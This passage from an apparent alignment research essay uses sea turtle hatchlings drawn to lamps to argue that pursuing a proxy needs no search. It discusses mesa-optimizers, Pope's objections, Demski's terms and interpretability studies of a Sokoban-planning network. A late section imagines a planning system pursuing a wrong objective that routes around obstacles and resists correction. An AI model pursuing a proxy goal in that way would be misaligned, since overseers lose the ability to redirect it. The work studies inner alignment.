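2. Each response tracks a proxy, not fitness itself.
3. When the proxy and fitness come apart, the response continues competently.
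4. The response involves no search.
5. Therefore, search is not necessary for competent pursuit of a proxy.

One case is enough to establish the conclusion if it satisfies all four premises. Showing that one animal does no search and a different animal stays competent would not be enough. The cases differ a good deal in which premises they support.

| Premise | Best case | Weakest case |
|---|---|---|
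| Selection favored the response for its effect on fitness | Hatchlings, which often die if they don't reach the water quickly | Chicks pecking at red rods, a preference that may be a by-product of their nervous system |
| The response tracks a proxy | Mayflies, because the test sheets separated polarization from brightness and smell | Beetles on bottles, because nobody has tested color and bumps separately |
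| It continues competently | Misoriented hatchlings, which crawl steadily to the lamp | Insects at lamps, which stall and crash |
| It involves no search | Insects at lamps, because a simple steering rule produces similar paths | Beetles on bottles, because biologists have tested so little |

Insects at lamps are the strongest evidence that an animal can pursue a proxy without search, but the weakest evidence that it can do so competently, so they aren't enough on their own. Misoriented sea turtle hatchlings are the best case overall. Mayflies are nearly as good a case because they mate and lay eggs over asphalt much as they do over water, but nobody has studied how they choose where to do so.

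For the hatchlings, the premise most open to doubt is that they do not search. Nobody has given them a proper detour test, and the answer also depends on what counts as search. If a hatchling detects the brightest direction all at once, it is comparing many directions and taking the best, which is a little like search, although it compares what it sees now rather than what it predicts would happen if it went each way. The premise is therefore safe if search requires predicting outcomes, but less safe on a looser definition.

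These cases show only that pursuing a proxy doesn't require search, which may still be common and important. The hatchling is a stronger example than a thermostat with a candle under it, because a thermostat does very little and an engineer designed it. The hatchling's response evolved without foresight, and it takes the animal across a beach it has never seen. It is also a real example, unlike Barnett's imaginary lunar lander.

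### Comparing selection with training

The implications for AI depend partly on how closely training resembles natural selection. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *base optimizer* for any process that searches for a system that scores well. A learning algorithm is one, because it adjusts a neural network's parameters to improve its score. Natural selection is roughly another, because it keeps the genomes that leave the most copies. The resulting system may not do any optimizing itself. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a design that would.

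Hubinger and colleagues call the resulting system a *mesa-optimizer* if it does search, and their example from evolution is humans. People make plans, sometimes for things that do nothing to spread their genes, such as a life without children. Hubinger and colleagues call this an "evocative analogy" and don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the objective a mesa-optimizer uses in its search from its *behavioral objective*, the one its behavior appears to serve. Any object has a behavioral objective, but a bottle cap's may just be to behave like a bottle cap, which isn't useful to know. The paper suggests that a system that searches is more likely to have a meaningful one. The sea turtle hatchling is an exception, because it probably does no search but its behavioral objective still helps predict where it will crawl.

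Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) makes a related point about organisms in general, that they carry out the adaptations they inherited and don't aim at fitness. The title and the idea come from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their reason, which is that selection can't "see" an individual organism in a specific situation and fit its behavior to it.

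Selection works on averages. If a response leads to a result r₁ in one situation, r₂ in another and so on, and p₁, p₂ and so on are how often those situations occur, its average result is

p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

A situation that never occurs has a p of zero and adds nothing to the sum, however bad the result would be. Before there were lamps, hatchlings never encountered a lamp-lit beach. Similarly, an agent that always found the coin at the right-hand end of a level never encountered one with the coin in the middle. In both cases, following the proxy could score as well as following the real target.

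This is the strongest reason for the comparison, and it doesn't require training and selection to be alike in other ways. It also suggests a difference, which is that people who train a network can add situations on purpose, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in a few training levels, while nobody could have exposed ancestral turtles to street lamps.

### Pope's objections

Some writers argue that evolution built human brains, whose abilities then grew far faster than evolution could have improved them, and that training may likewise build something inside an AI system that suddenly becomes much more capable. Pope (2023) disputes this prediction in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, but his objections also matter for proxies.

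One objection to comparing AI training with evolution is that selection shapes how animals learn but has much less direct control over what they do. Animals learn throughout their lives, and when they die, what they learned is lost. Selection then slightly changes the mix of inherited traits. But training an AI system repeatedly adjusts the same network whose behavior it scores. Pope therefore thinks that learning within a single human life is a much better comparison for AI training than evolution.

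*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, calls part of this account misleading about evolutionary history. People do pass on much of what they learn, but the dispute hardly affects the turtle case, because turtles never meet their parents and so can't learn from them.

Pope's other objection is that humans are a poor example of misgeneralization. Writers on AI often point out that people evolved without ice cream and now like it too much. Pope replies that a person eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and becomes more likely to eat it again, which is how reward normally works. In machine learning, misgeneralization usually means that a system trained in one environment behaves badly in another. Pope sees an ancestral gazelle hunter and a modern person as two fresh copies of a learning system that learned from different experiences, rather than as one system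 that learned in the first environment and then moved to the second.

This is a good objection to the ice cream example, but it doesn't apply to an unlearned reflex. A hatchling crawling up a lit beach has had no chance to learn about lamps and has never been rewarded for approaching one. It is using an inherited response in conditions different from those in which the response evolved. This is close to what Pope himself requires of misgeneralization, with selection in place of training. The objection about learning is also much weaker here, because little or no learning comes between the genes and the crawl. Genes still act through the growth of a brain, though, so even a reflex isn't a direct copy of what selection favored.

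A simulation that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991 helps separate the two kinds of case. Their simulated creatures lived among food, obstacles and predators, and each had two neural networks. An *action network* turned what the creature sensed into movement, and an *evaluation network* rated how good its situation was. The genes fixed the evaluation network for life but set only the starting point of the action network. The creature learned by adjusting its action network to get better evaluations, so one with a bad evaluation network would get steadily better at doing harmful things.

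A hatchling is like a creature that uses its inherited action network unchanged. A person who learns to like ice cream is more like one that has changed its actions to suit an inherited evaluation. Some trapped animals, such as gannets, are closer to the person. Gannets follow fishing boats because they have learned that boats provide fish, so Pope could say the same of them as he says of people and ice cream. Gull chicks are somewhere in between, since they peck at red things from the start and then learn quickly. Pope's objections therefore count against using gannets as examples of misgeneralization, but hardly at all against using hatchlings.

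One could also compare a language model's training with evolution and its use with an animal's lifetime. A long period of training sets the model's parameters, and the model then adapts to a user's text without changing them. This makes the comparison with selection less odd than Pope suggests, although training gives a model far more knowledge of the world than any genome contains.

Pope is right that selection is cruder than training. It can't control an animal's experiences or correct a reward that turns out to favor the wrong thing. So we can't use the number of trapped species to estimate how often AI systems will pursue proxies. The evidence that trained systems pursue proxies at all comes from experiments on them, such as the one with the coin. The hatchlings clearly show that a simple mechanism is enough to produce the mistake.

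### Mesa-search and mesa-control

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Abram Demski defines two terms to distinguish searching from merely steering in trained systems. A *mesa-searcher* runs an internal search, such as a planning algorithm, to achieve an objective. A *mesa-controller* is any system that steers effectively toward an objective, whether by searching, following a thermostat-like rule or using memorized responses. This term includes systems that search, unlike "controller" in the narrower sense that applies to hatchlings.

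Demski prefers the broader term partly because he finds "search" very ambiguous. He describes a continuum that begins with a system that tries every possible strategy, followed by one that uses shortcuts to try fewer. Methods such as binary search come next, which go through possibilities but use the problem's structure, and then methods such as calculus, which find an answer directly. Decision trees are near the other end, and lookup tables, which only store answers, are last. A hatchling's response probably belongs near the decision trees, because it involves little computation but works on beaches that no turtle has seen, whereas a table of stored answers would not.

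He also argues that an equally effective mesa-searcher and mesa-controller are equally worrying, because only the consequences matter. This is true, but two systems that are equally effective in one environment may not be in another.

Richard Ngo objected that Demski's definition covers any highly competent *policy*, which is a system's way of choosing actions. Demski accepted this and suggested excluding systems that are completely *myopic*, meaning roughly that they don't steer anything beyond the present answer, though he wasn't sure how to define myopia exactly. The hatchling shows the difficulty, because each of its turns depends only on the light at that moment, yet the turns add up to a crawl in one direction.

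Demski is more doubtful about systems that don't represent an objective. Such a system might learn one harmful behavior, but there would be little reason to expect it to learn another that served the same wrong objective. If a system instead stored the objective and worked out its behavior from it, one mistake could affect everything it did. The known behavior of hatchlings fits this account. They crawl toward lamps, and light also attracts them in the water, but nobody has reported one digging under a fence to reach a lamp.

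### A network that learned to plan

The hatchlings show that a system can pursue a proxy without search, but a trained system may learn to search even if nobody builds a planner into it. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. A careless push can make a level unsolvable, so looking ahead helps.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban by *model-free* reinforcement learning, meaning that its designers gave it no explicit model for predicting the results of its actions. The paper counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

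The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict two things about each square of the grid from the network's internal activity: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The classifiers did far better than similar ones that could see only the board, so the network was representing its own future moves. Together, the predictions looked like routes from the boxes to the targets. Sometimes the network formed a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one because the direct route was blocked. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the predictions of its later moves became more accurate.

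A network might contain a readable route without using it, so Bush and colleagues tested for this in levels with a short way and a long way. They changed the network's internal activity to mark the short way as squares it would never use, and to point it toward the start of the long way. Depending on which layer they changed, the network then solved the level by walking the long way in 90% to 99% of trials, compared with 28% to 34% after random changes of similar size. When the choice was between two routes for pushing a box, the changes worked in 56% to 81% of trials, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. The plans therefore influence behavior, though the effect was less reliable for boxes.

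*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how a Sokoban network plans. The network stores future moves in particular parts of its internal state, and the connections between them encode how each move changes a position, so the network has learned part of a model of the game by itself. It extends plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a plan meets an obstacle, negative values travel back along the plan and erase its last few steps, so a different route can replace it.

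In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides for a 2026 conference, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network they studied a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. It has 1.28 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the smallest version of the 2019 language model GPT-2. When they removed the negative values, the network ignored the wall. They found that it had learned to pace about before moving any boxes, which gave it more time to compute.

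These results don't show that training usually produces planning. Sokoban rewards looking ahead, and the networks do extra rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The Sokoban networks are evidence that planning can arise without anyone building it in, but because they plan toward the goal their designers intended, they aren't evidence that a network will plan in pursuit of a proxy.

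Whether search arises probably depends on the task. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* points out that a few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce a system that searches. But search seems to have helped humans survive on the savanna. Finding the sea on a dark beach is more like tic-tac-toe, because following brightness and keeping away from tall dark shapes usually works.

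### Two hatchlings and a fence

A hatchling 21 meters from a lamp could reach it by steering toward the light. A hatchling that had somehow learned the layout of the beach could instead compare routes and take the shortest one that ends at the lamp. On open sand, both would crawl straight to the lamp.

Now suppose there is a wire fence straight across their path, 16 meters from where they start and 5 meters short of the lamp. Its nearest end is 12 meters to one side. (All these distances are invented.) The steering hatchling crawls 16 meters and pushes against the wire. The planning hatchling heads for the end of the fence and then for the lamp, a distance of

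√(16² + 12²) + √(12² + 5²) = 20 + 13 = 33 meters.

It crawls 12 meters farther than it would have without the fence, and it reaches the lamp.

The steering hatchling could get past some obstacles. If the fence slanted, pushing toward the light might slide it along the wire to the end. But at this fence it is 5 meters from the lamp, and nothing in its response favors moving 13 meters away to get around. A hatchling that planned only one step ahead and tried to stay close to the lamp would also get stuck, because each step along the fence would take it farther from the lamp. Planning would help only if the hatchling could plan far enough ahead to include the way around the fence.

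Search therefore lets an animal reach a proxy from more places. A hatchling that only steers toward light needs to see the lamp and have a fairly clear path to it, while one that plans could walk away from the lamp, lose sight of it behind a building and still reach it. Similarly, the Sokoban network takes the long route when researchers mark its short one as unusable.

Whether a hatchling that could plan would keep heading for the lamp or correct its course depends on what it wants. It might want to reach the sea and wrongly believe that the lamp marks it, or it might want to reach the light itself.

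| What happens | Steers toward light | Plans to reach the sea but is wrong about where it is | Plans to reach the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fence blocks the way | Stops at the fence | Goes around | Goes around |
| Someone shields the lamp | Turns toward the sea if that side is now brighter | May go on to where it expects the sea | May look for a way past the shield |
| It finds out where the sea is | Carries on toward the lamp | Turns back | Carries on toward the lamp |

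The hatchling that only steers toward light is the easiest to correct by changing its surroundings, because changing the light changes where it goes, but it can't use information. The hatchling that plans to reach the sea is the easiest to correct with information, because one fact about the beach would change its whole route. The hatchling that plans to reach the light is the hardest to correct, because knowing the beach better only helps it find the lamp, and anyone trying to keep it away would have to anticipate every route it might take.

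This comparison supports Hubinger's view that search makes a misdirected system more dangerous, though the steering hatchling is still not safe. The fence keeps it off the road but doesn't send it back to the sea, and the hatchling may push at the wire until it is exhausted. A simple response can also do great harm if many animals share it, as when mayflies lay their eggs on a road.

A system that searches may be easier to correct than a controller, because its objective may be stored in one place. A researcher who could find and change that objective would change every plan that followed from it. A controller may have no such place, so each response might need its own correction. Researchers can't yet rely on this advantage of search, because even in the small Sokoban network they have worked out only part of how the planning works.

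### People and sugar

People plan better than any other animal, but they still pursue proxies. Yudkowsky's example is the taste for sugar and fat, which once led people to scarce calories and now leads many to overeat. He calls ice cream a *superstimulus*, or supernormal stimulus, because it contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. This may be true of the combination, but honey contains more sugar than ice cream. The ingredients alone also don't show that people respond more strongly to ice cream than to natural foods.

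The taste doesn't adjust to its consequences. LessWrong Wiki points out that if taste buds were trying to maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins and minerals might start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. People learn to like particular foods by eating them, so Pope's objection still applies and this isn't a clean example of misgeneralization. But it does show that being able to plan doesn't remove proxy-driven behavior. A person who wants ice cream and finds the shop closed will think of another shop, much as the planning hatchling finds the end of the fence.

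Knowing that a drive is a proxy doesn't remove the drive either. *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of the sex drive, which was a reliable proxy for reproduction before contraceptives. People who know this don't start wanting only to reproduce. The writer reports wanting children anyway, so people evidently evolved more than one motive that leads to reproduction.

Planning can also help people resist a proxy. In *Evolution of the polycrisis*, Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) treat eating too much sugar as an evolutionary trap for individuals. They count harm to well-being as well as to survival and reproduction, and they think any account of human traps has to allow for people's ability to reflect and look ahead. Someone who knows they can't resist ice cream can decide not to keep any at home. This works only if they also care about something else, such as their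 health, and act on it before the ice cream is within reach.
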